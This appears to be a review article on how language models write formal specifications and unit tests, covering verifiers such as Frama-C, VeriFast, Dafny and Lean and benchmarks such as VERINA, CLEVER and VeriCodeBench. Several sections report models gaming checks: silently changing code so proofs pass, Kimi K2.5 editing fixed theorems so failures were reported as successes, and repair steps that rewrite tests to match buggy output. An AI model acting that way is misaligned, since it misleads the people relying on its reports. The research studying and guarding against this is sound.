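| Wrong | fails | 60% or more | not considered |
| Weak | succeeds | 60% or more | 10% or less |
| Misled | succeeds | under 60%, or: | over 10% |

The researchers put a specification in a fifth class, *other*, if E-ACSL could not run enough of the tests, too many runs timed out, or they could not calculate the rates from the runs.

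These rules are rough. The requirement that the result be greater than both a and b would count as correct because it rejects every wrong run, even though it also rejects every right one. The rule for misled specifications is also puzzling. Once Frama-C has proved "equal to a" for the faulty program, that condition should hold on every run, so by the table it would count as weak. A run could still violate a proved specification in special cases, for example if the input breaks the precondition.

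Agreement with the human labels was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.5). The table breaks down the labels for the 150 specifications.

| Class | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41 | 29 |
| Wrong | 27 | 16 |
| Misled | 48 | 45 |
| Weak | 27 | 30 |
| Other | 7 | 30 |

The researchers also used these 150 specifications to choose the thresholds, so the measured agreement may be too high. However, moving any one threshold changed at most 2.1% of the labels for any model.

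### Specifications for the incorrect programs

About a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that counted as correct, whichever model wrote it.

| Result for 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Correct | 222 (24.6%) | 235 (26.0%) | 219 (24.3%) |
| Wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
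| Weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Other | 82 | 303 | 116 |

GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors than the other two models but produced few additional correct specifications, partly because of how they were counted. Its specifications often used helper definitions and axioms that E-ACSL could not handle, so 303 of them, or 42% of those with valid syntax, were classified as "other". If all of these were faithful, its share of faithful specifications would be 60% instead of 26%. The true share is probably between the two. In a sample of 50 GPT-5.5 specifications, human labelers found 15 correct ones, while the automatic method found 7.

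For each model, Frama-C proved between 33 and 83 specifications of incorrect programs. Misled specifications, which copy the program's mistake, outnumbered weak ones for every model, and human labelers also found more misled specifications (48) than weak ones (27). Copying the mistake was therefore the models' main problem here, and their tendency to follow existing code also affects the unit tests they write. Asking for more detailed specifications would not stop the copying, since a misled specification can be very detailed.

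Simple programs were not safer in this respect. For incorrect programs without branches or loops, 29 of GPT-5.4-mini's 67 valid specifications passed, 17 of them misled. For incorrect programs with nested loops, none of GPT-5.5's 207 valid specifications passed. This was because Frama-C stopped nearly all programs with nested loops, including correct ones, of which only 5 out of 172 passed.

The same comparison over the whole set shows how strongly a proof indicates that a program is correct. With the requirement and the code as input, GPT-5.5's specifications passed for 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of incorrect ones. In an even mix of correct and incorrect programs, about 87% of the passes would then come from correct programs. The figure would be 67% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 61% for GPT-5.4-mini. A failure would be almost uninformative, because even with GPT-5.5 only 56% of the failures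 would come from incorrect programs, which make up half the mix.

### Models that notice the bug and copy it anyway

A model may detect a bug and still write a specification that reflects it. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to write ACSL specifications for 50 C programs in which they had planted small bugs. They gave the model only the code and read the reasoning it produced before each answer. The model detected the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. Replacing the function names with meaningless ones made little difference.

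In every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 settled on describing the code it was given. One program was supposed to check whether a string is a palindrome, but it began by comparing the first letter with the null character that ends every C string. The model identified the mistake in its reasoning but concluded that the task was to annotate the code as given. When the researchers changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behavior, the specifications came closer to describing what the programs should have done.

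This qualitative study did not count how many specifications became faithful. The prompt also can't fully explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who supplied the requirement and asked for a specification to check the code against it. Still, some misled specifications may come from a model following its instructions too literally, which is easier to fix than a failure to understand the program.

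### Repairing a specification without knowing which side is wrong

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the code's influence with a procedure called RULER. The model first derives the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It is then given the code and writes the full specification. After each attempt, an LLM judge decides whether to continue based on the requirement, the specification and Frama-C's output. Unlike most repair procedures, RULER can stop after a failed proof if the judge classifies the specification as already matching the requirement.

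For correct programs, the full procedure raised the share of successful proofs from 18.5% to 24.3%. The table shows its effect on the 903 incorrect programs.

| Model | Valid syntax: basic prompt | Correct: basic prompt | Correct: two stages | Valid syntax: with repair | Correct: with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 220 | 676 | 291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 256 | 846 | 251 |
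| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 204 | 683 | 257 |

Separating the requirement from the code helped only GPT-5.5. Adding repair raised the overall share of correct specifications from 25.0% to 29.5%, but mostly by fixing syntax errors. Among specifications with valid syntax, the share that counted as correct fell for all three models, from 45% to 43% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 32% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 43% to 38% for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

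Repairing a specification is harder when the program is incorrect, because a specification that fails may already be faithful, and further changes can then only make it worse. GPT-5.5's share of correct specifications peaked after the first round of repair and then declined, so the judge evidently did not stop the repairs at the right time.

### Asking a model directly

A user could also skip the formal specification and ask a model whether the program meets the requirement. In *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the code piece by piece and describes in English what is true of the variables after each piece. It then adds these descriptions to the code as comments and uses them to judge the program. No verifier checks the judgement, so it is not a proof.

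One example is a program that should find the largest product of any sublist. Because one line is indented wrongly, the program updates its best result only once, after the loop ends. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found the bug in 15% of its answers without the descriptions and 85% with them.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt HoarePrompt for C and ran it on 557 of their programs. The next table compares its verdicts with the results of formal verification using the basic prompt, where a program counts as accepted if the proof succeeded. The formal verification results cover all 1,403 programs, so the comparison is approximate.

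| Model | HoarePrompt: correct programs accepted | HoarePrompt: incorrect programs accepted | Proof: correct programs accepted | Proof: incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 6.4% | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78.5% | 24.9% | 15.6% | 7.6% |

The formal method accepted fewer incorrect programs, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 was much better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

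The published comparison understates the formal method's performance. Wang and colleagues summarize each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. They report 0.81 for HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 and −0.47 for the basic formal method. A negative value would mean that users could do better by believing the opposite of each verdict. But the calculation counts an incorrect program as wrongly accepted whenever its specification was not in the "correct" class, even if the proof failed and the user would have rejected the program. If only successful proofs count as acceptance, the formal method's coefficient is about 0.33, which is better than guessing but still well below HoarePrompt's.

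HoarePrompt has an optional step for loops in which the model describes the first three passes separately before summarizing the whole loop. Bouras and colleagues found that this step improved the coefficient by 26%. In the C experiment, it worsened results for all three models, lowering GPT-5.5's score from 0.81 to 0.41. It also nearly quadrupled the amount of text processed. The two studies used different models and programming languages, and neither explains the discrepancy.

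### Where the proofs break

Knowing which part of a specification made a proof fail helps in interpreting the failure. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that manage memory directly. It tracks which parts of memory each function may use, which requires many *auxiliary annotations*, the instructions and intermediate facts that guide the proof. These are separate from the *contract*, the preconditions and postconditions that describe what the function does. A simple function that adds an element to the end of a list had 16 lines of code and needed 34 lines of auxiliary annotations.

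Fan and colleagues took 303 functions from 60 C programs that had complete, verified specifications. They removed most of the annotations and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to supply the missing ones. These models are now old, and each had one attempt per task. Verification succeeded for 24.6% of outputs when the input described the function's behavior in English, 29.5% when it gave a formal contract, and 39.9% when the contract also included details that VeriFast requires. The overall rate was 31.4%, and the rate for functions with loops was 11.4%.

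The researchers then picked 50 functions that the models had often failed on and repaired 354 failed outputs by hand, recording each error they had to fix. Of the 1,652 errors, 23% were syntax or type errors. 71% were what they call *practical* errors, where the annotations gave VeriFast too little to complete the proof but were not logically wrong. Only 6% were *theoretical* errors, where the specification was logically wrong or insufficient.

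A practical error occurred in a function that merges two heaps, a kind of data structure. The smallest value in an empty heap is defined as the largest possible integer, but VeriFast applies that definition only after an annotation "opens" the heap. The model left out this annotation, so the proof failed even though the contract was correct. A theoretical error occurred in a function that fills an array with ten zeros. The model's loop invariant established that the array had ten elements but not that they were zero, so the final result did not follow.

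About 70% of all errors were in auxiliary annotations, mainly missing or unnecessary "open" and "close" instructions. Such errors can block a proof even if the contract is faithful. This supports Wang and colleagues' warning against treating a failed proof as a sign that the specification has caught a bug.

Errors in auxiliary annotations are less dangerous than errors in the contract. *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification (2025)* distinguishes two ways of dividing the work. If a person writes the main contract and the model adds only auxiliary annotations, a successful proof guarantees that the program meets that contract, because the verifier checks the annotations too. A bad loop invariant then wastes time but does not make the verifier accept a program that violates the contract. If the model also writes the main contract, a proof gives no such guarantee.

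### Changing the code to fit the specification

The guarantee also depends on the program staying the same. Models often return the whole program with the annotations inserted, and can change the code in the process. Misu and colleagues point out that existing methods do not check whether a model has silently altered the code to fit its specification. They do not measure how often this happens.

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a model that had to add loop invariants to a Dafny program that rearranges an array. The original code started the loop with `b := a+1`, but the model changed this to `b := a`, so any successful proof would have been about a different program. Banerjee and colleagues call such changes cheating and say that they inflated the scores of earlier systems, whose checks missed some of them. Their tool removes the annotations from the model's output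 and rejects the output unless the remaining code is identical to the original.

In the VeriFast study, 246 of 2,727 outputs (9.0%) contained changes to the source code that counted as altering its behavior. More than half of these outputs had compile errors, such as references to header files that don't exist, which a user would notice at once. Another 102 outputs (3.7% of the total) had small changes in behavior, such as an added or deleted `if` statement. Fan and colleagues did not establish whether the models changed the code to make the proof succeed.

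The models also weakened 116 of the contracts (4%), and 114 of these came from descriptions in English. These labels are less certain, because the researchers often disagreed about what the English meant. The models almost never weakened a contract when they started from a formal one, presumably because they had less to interpret.

Fan and colleagues note that a strict ban on code changes has a drawback, because some programs can't be verified without modification. The system in *From Natural Language to Verified C* explicitly allows such changes. It first makes up to five attempts to repair the specification alone and may then make up to three in which both the code and the specification can change. The model wrote the code, so there is no original program to protect. But when both can change, a successful proof no longer shows that the model fixed whichever one was wrong, so the system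 also automatically checks the result against the requirement.

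## Models that write the specification, the program and the proof

In *verifiable code generation*, a model turns a request into a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the proof in Dafny and Verus as non-executable annotations that enable the verifier to accept the program. In Lean, the proof is usually separate from the program. The program only has to meet the specification the model wrote, so a weaker specification leaves less to program and prove.

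*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FVAPPS, an earlier collection of Lean problems with model-written specifications. A candidate wants everyone's vote at the lowest cost. Each voter has a price but will vote for free once a certain number of others are voting for the candidate. The specification requires the cost to be at least 0, at most the sum of all prices, and 0 if no voter needs others to vote for the candidate first. It also includes one example, whose answer is 0. A program that always returns 0 meets all these requirements, and the proofs take about a line each. The specification doesn't require the cost to be the lowest possible, which would have taken a real algorithm and a proof that nothing cheaper works.

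### Testing a specification with the verifier

Many Dafny specifications can't be tested by running them, as Python assertions can, because they cover every integer or assert that some value exists. Lahiri's 2024 method uses the verifier to test them instead. The method needs examples of correct outputs but no reference program.

Take the function that finds the shared elements of two arrays. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], it should return [4,5]. The method has three steps:

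1. Replace the body of the function with code that fixes the inputs to these two arrays and returns [4,5].
2. Ask Dafny to prove that the postconditions hold in this one case. The specification counts as correct if the proof succeeds for every test.
3. Change the output, for example by dropping an element or inserting a random one, and ask again. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails, with up to five per test.

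In the example, the altered output [6] fails because 6 is not in both arrays. But [4] and [5] pass, so this specification scored only 0.6, even though human graders had called it "strong".

The third step exposed two more specifications that the graders had overrated. One, for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so any sufficiently large number satisfied it. The other, for removing a second array's elements from a first, required only that every element of the result be in the first array and not in the second, so an empty result satisfied it. The second step exposed the miscopied tests, because correct specifications failed on them. Apart from these cases, every specification that people had graded "strong" scored above 0.66 and every "weak" one scored below it.

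The third step treats a failed proof as a rejection, although a verifier can also fail because a proof is too hard. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely here, because the verifier has already proved the same statement for the right output and only one value has changed. Difficult proofs limited the second step, however. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier may have to check every smaller number as a possible divisor. The tool handled only 64 of 153 specifications, partly because of such difficulties and partly because it could not read some files.

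### Two benchmarks in Lean

Two benchmarks from 2025 instead compare the model's specification with a reference specification that people have checked, each in a different way.

In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 189 problems, partly from Dafny datasets and partly from students' work. To judge a specification, they first have a model try to prove that it is neither weaker nor stronger than the reference. If the attempt is inconclusive, they test the specification on right and wrong examples. One problem is to remove the element at position k of an array, counting from 0, so k must be less than the array's length. If a model's precondition requires k to be less than the length minus 1, it is too strong, and a test that removes the last element exposes the error. A test with k = 5 on an array of five elements exposes a precondition that is too weak because it allows k to equal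 the length.

CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. A specification counts only if the model also proves that it is equivalent to a hidden reference. For a function that adds two numbers, a model wrote result = x + y and had to prove this equivalent to the reference, result − x − y = 0. The addition problem was the only one that any model solved from start to finish.

The table gives the best result for each step. In CLEVER, these results came from different models. The VERINA column covers only general-purpose models with one attempt per problem.

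| Best result in 2025 | VERINA (general-purpose models) | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 52.3% (passes tests or proof) | 1.9% (proved equivalent) |
| Code | 72.6% (passes tests) | 83.2% (compiles and passes example tests) |
| Proof | 4.9% (for a given program) | 8.7% (for the model's own program) |
| All steps | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The two specification figures differ so much mainly because CLEVER's figure also depends on the model's ability to write proofs. A faithful specification counts as a failure if the model can't prove the equivalence within the 600 seconds allowed for the whole problem.

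Specialized models did better on VERINA's proofs, as did models allowed repeated attempts. Goedel Prover V2, which was trained to prove theorems, succeeded on 11.2% of them in one attempt. The best rate was 20.1%, when models could revise a proof up to 64 times using Lean's error messages.

In both benchmarks, the final proof must show that the program meets the reference specification, not the model's own. Ye and colleagues chose this rule because a model could otherwise write a program and a specification that are practically identical, which would make the proof trivial. The rule also means that a mistake in the model's specification does not affect the proof.

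### Half of the reference specifications were wrong

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the CLEVER experiment with newer models that could use Lean's tools and revise their work. The table shows how many of the 161 problems each model solved. Where a model was tested with more than one prompt, the table gives its best result.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
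|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 67 | 60 | 46 |
| Specification judged valid | 159 | 150 | 140 |
| Program proved against the reference | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| All steps, by CLEVER's rules | 59 | 56 | 35 |

Most of the gap between the first two rows came from the benchmark. The models found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all of these findings. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing it.

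In 48 of the 80 problems, the writers made mistakes with features of Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where they meant "if". For example, they might write "the input is valid and the result is positive" instead of "if the input is valid, the result is positive". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid. In another 12 problems, missing parentheses changed the meaning. The most common error unrelated to Lean was misinterpreting the request, which affected 21 problems. Opus 4.6 made few Lean-related errors. Its wrong specifications mostly lacked a requirement.

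Some requests also had more than one defensible reading. For example, one required dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but left unclear whether a single-digit month was acceptable. For 13 problems, the reference was sound but Opus 4.6 never produced a specification equivalent to it, even when asked to list all the defensible readings.

A proof of equivalence can also succeed merely because no program can meet either specification. CLEVER's theorem states that a program meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other on all inputs, so the theorem is true when both sides are always false. Opus 4.6 proved two such equivalences.

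The flawed references also provide some evidence that weak specifications are easier to satisfy. There were 81 flawed references, counting one more problem that had a faulty helper definition. In 17 of them, the type of error suggested that the specification was too weak. Opus 4.6 wrote and proved a program for 13 of those 17, but for only 21 of the other 64.

The second row of the table is less certain than the others because a specification counted as valid if the model that wrote it judged it an acceptable reading of the request. Sosso and colleagues checked Opus 4.6's arguments by hand and found them reliable, but the outside review by the CLEVER team covered only the faults in the benchmark.

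In early runs, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave unchanged, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. The researchers added a check that restored the original text and told the model to continue.

### When the model has to use its own specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* introduced VeriCodeBench in September 2026 to measure how a model's specification errors affect the later steps. The benchmark has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python, with a different verifier for each language. The model, which never sees the reference, writes a specification from the request and then has to write a program that meets it.

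For each problem, the researchers wrote a list of requirements by hand. An automatic solver checks whether the model's postconditions imply each required postcondition. For preconditions, it checks whether the required ones imply the model's, so that a model gets no credit for excluding valid inputs. A problem counts as solved only if the specification covers the whole list and the verifier accepts the program.

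The scoring can be too lenient or too strict. The solver checks whether any group of clauses matches a required precondition, so it might miss an additional clause that excludes valid inputs. It can also miss a requirement that the model expressed in an unexpected way. One Rust problem required removing the last element of a list. A specification that stated the new length and the unchanged elements separately received full credit. Another described the remaining list in a single equation, which may well have meant the same thing, but it received credit for only two of the three requirements.

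The table shows the number of problems out of 400. In the first three columns of results, the models had one attempt and no repair.

| Model | Own specification: program accepted | Own specification: solved | Correct specification supplied: program accepted | CodeNova: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 222 | 117 | 323 | 142 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 322 | 205 | 349 | 199 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 254 | 142 | 343 | 183 |
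| Claude Sonnet 5 | 338 | 239 | 376 | 262 |

When the models wrote their own specifications, the verifier accepted programs for 71% of the problems, but the models solved only about 44%. Nearly four in ten accepted programs were therefore proved against a specification that did not cover everything on the list. When the researchers supplied correct specifications, which covered the whole list, the verifier accepted 87% of the programs, roughly double the 44% solved before.

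Part of this difference comes from gaps in the requests rather than mistakes by the models. Where a request left a detail open, the researchers settled it in their reference specification, so a model given that specification had information that the request did not contain.

### Errors that the proof step does not catch

One Python function was meant to return x if a flag was true and y if it was false. The model's first specification covered only the true case, so a program that always returned x would have passed.

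Two Rust problems involved multiplications whose results could be too large for their type. Kimi-K2.7-Code's own specifications did not require the multiplication to be safe, and its programs passed. With the correct specifications, its programs failed because the verifier found a possible overflow, so the better specifications lowered the model's apparent success rate.

The opposite also happened in Rust, where better specifications allowed some failed programs to be accepted. Kimi had 91 accepted programs with either its own specifications or the correct ones, but only 57 of the 91 based on its own specifications counted as solved.

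An omission can also make a proof harder. One C function had to double every number in an array. The model's specification did not make clear that the doubled numbers would fit their type, and the proof annotations were also incomplete. Frama-C proved 12 of 13 conditions and timed out on the other, and repairing the program didn't help. With the correct specification, Frama-C proved all 14 conditions for a new program.

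### What CodeNova adds

In CodeNova, the procedure proposed with VeriCodeBench, the model lists the individual requirements in the request before formalizing them. If a proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error messages to plan repairs to the program and tries several versions. It can't change the specification during repair, so it can't make the proof succeed by deleting a requirement.

The researchers tested the two halves separately. These are averages over all four models and languages:

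| Method | Program accepted | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| Repair only | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| More careful specification only | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| CodeNova (both) | 75.7% | 49.1% |

Repair without the more careful specification produced the most programs that the verifier accepted, but CodeNova solved more problems. Across all the tests, repair alone added 148 accepted programs but only 46 solved problems, because it could not add anything missing from the specification.

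The more careful specifications covered more of the required list on average in every combination of model and language, but they were often harder to prove. In one C problem, a function adds the number stored at location b to the number stored at location a. The first specification described only the new value at a, and the program passed. The more careful one also required the value at b to stay the same. The proof failed because this is false if a and b are the same location, and the specification didn't rule that out.

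Repair made up for some of these losses. For a Java function that finds the smallest number in an array, the verifier could not confirm that the current minimum occurred in the part already searched. The model changed the program to also store the minimum's position, which gave the verifier a specific element to check.

CodeNova raised Claude Sonnet 5's total from 239 to 262 but slightly lowered Kimi's, because Kimi solved 43 Rust problems with CodeNova and 57 without it. Even with CodeNova, the models did much better when they had a correct specification. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* reports this gap in accepted programs as 12.4 percentage points, but its results for individual models and languages give an average gap of 17 points.

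### Proofs are no longer the main obstacle

The low proof rates from 2025 are weak evidence about current models. In a preliminary experiment on VERINA, Sosso and colleagues gave a Claude-based agent the reference programs and specifications, and it completed the proofs for 159 of the 183 problems whose references were correct. In *P³* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had to write the program as well as the proof. It succeeded on 59.3% of VERINA's problems with a plain setup and 72.0% when it planned the program and proof together.

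*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar.

In all three cases, the specification came with the problem, so none of them gives a newer figure than VERINA's 52.3% for specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* also leaves open how well its results apply to customers' software, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

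The CLEVER audit suggests that newer models write much better specifications than 2025 models did, at least for short, familiar functions. VeriCodeBench used a stricter measure and its results were less favorable, but it tested only four models, none from OpenAI or Google, and its problems are also single functions. With its own specifications and one attempt per problem, Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the four, solved 30% of the problems in C, its lowest result, and 76% in Python, its highest. With correct specifications, the verifier accepted between 87% and 98% of its programs, depending on the language.

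## Unit tests that record what the code does

A *unit test* calls a single function and compares the result with an expected value. A model can take that value from a description of what the function should do or from the code itself. If the value comes from the code, the test will pass even where the code is wrong.

Take a function that should count the days from one day to another:

```
def days_between(start, end):
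    return start - end
```

For days 3 and 5 the answer should be 2, but the subtraction is the wrong way round and the function returns −2. A model that works out the expected value from this code will write:

```
assert days_between(3, 5) == -2
```

This test is a misled specification for a single input. It passes, and it raises *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, because it runs the function's only line. Coverage doesn't depend on what the assertion expects, so a correct test would add the same amount. When someone later corrects the subtraction, the function returns 2 and the test fails, and the developer has to find out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

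Older test generators record the code's current behavior on purpose. EvoSuite, a tool for Java, runs the program and writes assertions that match the results. These assertions are useful for *regression testing*, which checks whether a later change alters existing behavior, but they can't show that the current version is wrong. Language models might do better because they can predict the intended result from names, comments and similar code in their training data.

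### Judging assertions on correct and buggy code

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested this possibility on 24 open-source Java projects. They showed models a method, a test without its assertion, and a candidate assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The method was either the original, which they assumed to be correct, or a mutant. The table shows how often the models judged the assertion correctly when the prompt also included the method's documentation and the whole class.

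| Model | Right assertion, correct code | Right assertion, buggy code | Wrong assertion, correct code | Wrong assertion, buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 62.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% | 81.1% | 96.1% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% | not tested | not tested |

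The first two columns of results use the same assertions and differ only in the code. Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was buggy. The drop was 7 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 27 for GPT-5-mini, the newest model. In one case, a method should have returned the largest possible integer. A model rejected the assertion that checked for this value, writing that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

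The high figures in the last column may not apply to tests that copy a bug. Such a test is a wrong assertion on buggy code, but the wrong assertions in this experiment came from models that had seen the correct code. They weren't written to match the mutants, so most of them probably contradicted both versions of the code.

The first column is hard to interpret too, because three of the models rejected 40% to 56% of correct assertions even when the code was correct. When the researchers asked why, the model often replied that the assertion it had rejected was correct but too vague.

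Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, or having it summarize the method first, made little difference. The names of tests and variables mattered more. In tests written by developers, a name such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` describes what should happen. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced these names with `test0`, `var0` and so on, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%.

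The researchers also had the four older models write assertions, but only for correct code. With the whole class in the prompt, 62% to 77% of single assertions passed. To compare the models with EvoSuite, they asked for five assertions per test and kept the tests for which at least one passed. They then ran these tests against new mutants, once with the model's assertions and once with EvoSuite's. The models' assertions caught 18% to 21% of the mutants and EvoSuite's caught 17% to 20%. The models did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by 2.4 percentage points at most, and some of that difference may come from having several assertions per test. These comparisons measure how well the tests would detect a later change to working code, not whether they would find an existing bug.

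### Writing the code before the tests

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write tests for programs known to be faulty. They collected the programs by asking five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve Python tasks from three benchmarks, ten times each. From the solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers, they chose the one that failed the fewest benchmark tests for each task, excluding any that failed more than half. A generated test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they did not revise assertions in response to failures.

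The researchers asked five models to write tests under two conditions. In the first, the conversation already contained the task description and the faulty program, as if the model had just written it. In the second, the model saw only the task description, in a new conversation. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. All five models did worse when the conversation included the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. They still had the task description, so missing information can't explain the drop.

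The models detected fewer faults even when they got the description and the code together in a single request, so a long conversation was not the cause either. Their detection rate was on average 13 points lower than with the description alone and only 2 points higher than with the code alone. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Asking the models to summarize the code, reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap.

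Tests written from the description detected more faults even though there were not more of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it had the code and checked its own work, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage was above 90% for nearly every method and model, so it can't explain the difference either. Konstantinou and colleagues also measured how often a test reached an input on which the faulty program and the reference gave different answers. Tests written from the description often did this less than the others, yet they detected more faults. The other tests reached the faulty behavior but often had the wrong expected value.

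On one benchmark, the researchers repeated the experiment with three kinds of deliberately weakened task descriptions. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults on average than tests written from the original description and the code together.

Even so, tests written from the full description missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to catch, and a model may misread a task in the same way twice. The researchers also did not directly measure whether the assertions were correct, so a developer can't use the detection rates to estimate the number of false alarms.

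### How automatic repair hides a bug

In that experiment, a correct test that failed on a faulty program stayed as it was. Many test generators would have changed it. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025), in *YATE*, describe a generator for Java that repairs tests in several ways, including a step called "oracle fixing". Applied to the function `days_between`, that step would work as follows:

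1. The model guesses from the function's name that the result for days 3 and 5 should be 2, and writes an assertion that expects 2.
2. YATE runs the test. The function returns −2, so the test fails.
3. YATE replaces the expected value with the observed one, −2.
4. The test now passes, and YATE keeps it.

The original test was right and would have exposed the bug. The repair turned it into a test that protects the bug.

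Similar rules cover other assertions. If a test asserts that a condition is true but it is false, YATE reverses the assertion. If the program throws an exception, YATE usually rewrites the test to expect that exception. When these rules don't work, YATE sends the error log to the model, which rewrites the assertion to match the result. By default, this repeats for up to three rounds.

YATE does better than a basic method by the usual measures. The basic method let the model repair tests that did not compile, but not tests that failed. When GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for whole classes, 1,633 of 3,232 tests (51%) passed with the basic method and 4,462 of 4,948 (90%) passed with YATE. The share of mutants caught rose from 22% to 41%. However, 1,232 of the basic method's tests compiled but failed. Many of these probably had wrong expected values, while others may have revealed real bugs, and the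 pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Konstantinou and colleagues justify this step for regression testing, where the current behavior is the standard. EvoSuite and other tools take a similar step. But a developer may mistake the passing tests for evidence that the code is right. A tool that discards failing tests creates the same problem, because it keeps only the tests that match what the code does.

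### Following the tests through a project's history

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often such tests assert buggy behavior and what happens to them as a project changes. They took 145 accepted *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

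The researchers introduced small faults into the functions each pull request changed, and sometimes into other methods of the same class. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model that saw both versions could write a test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a regression test for each of 16,416 faults. It saw the code before the change and the faulty code after it, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

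The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code, which sorted the tests into four classes. The examples in the table again use `days_between(3, 5)`.

| Class | Example: the result is | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2 | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | −2 | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
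| Weak | an integer | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 3 | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The fault-revealing tests appear in this table only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last turn. An ordinary tool would have discarded them, along with the invalid ones. Of the tests it would have kept, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault, and none revealed it.

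Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception. In one SciPy function, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test required that error. Even without the tests that expected exceptions, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one of the introduced faults led to a fault-enforcing test.

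Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests. After each one, they put the same fault back into the updated code and ran the test with and without the fault. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still enforced their fault. Almost all the others stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code, which removed the fault but left the outdated test in the project. The generated tests exposed only seven faults, all in pandas, because changes elsewhere in the code made the program crash.

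The study's design partly explains this persistence. Nobody edits the generated tests, and the researchers restore the fault each time, so a test can stop enforcing the fault only if the surrounding code changes. The results for the developers' own tests are more informative. These tests caught the fault at some later point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases, so in most cases no test in the project conflicted with the generated one.

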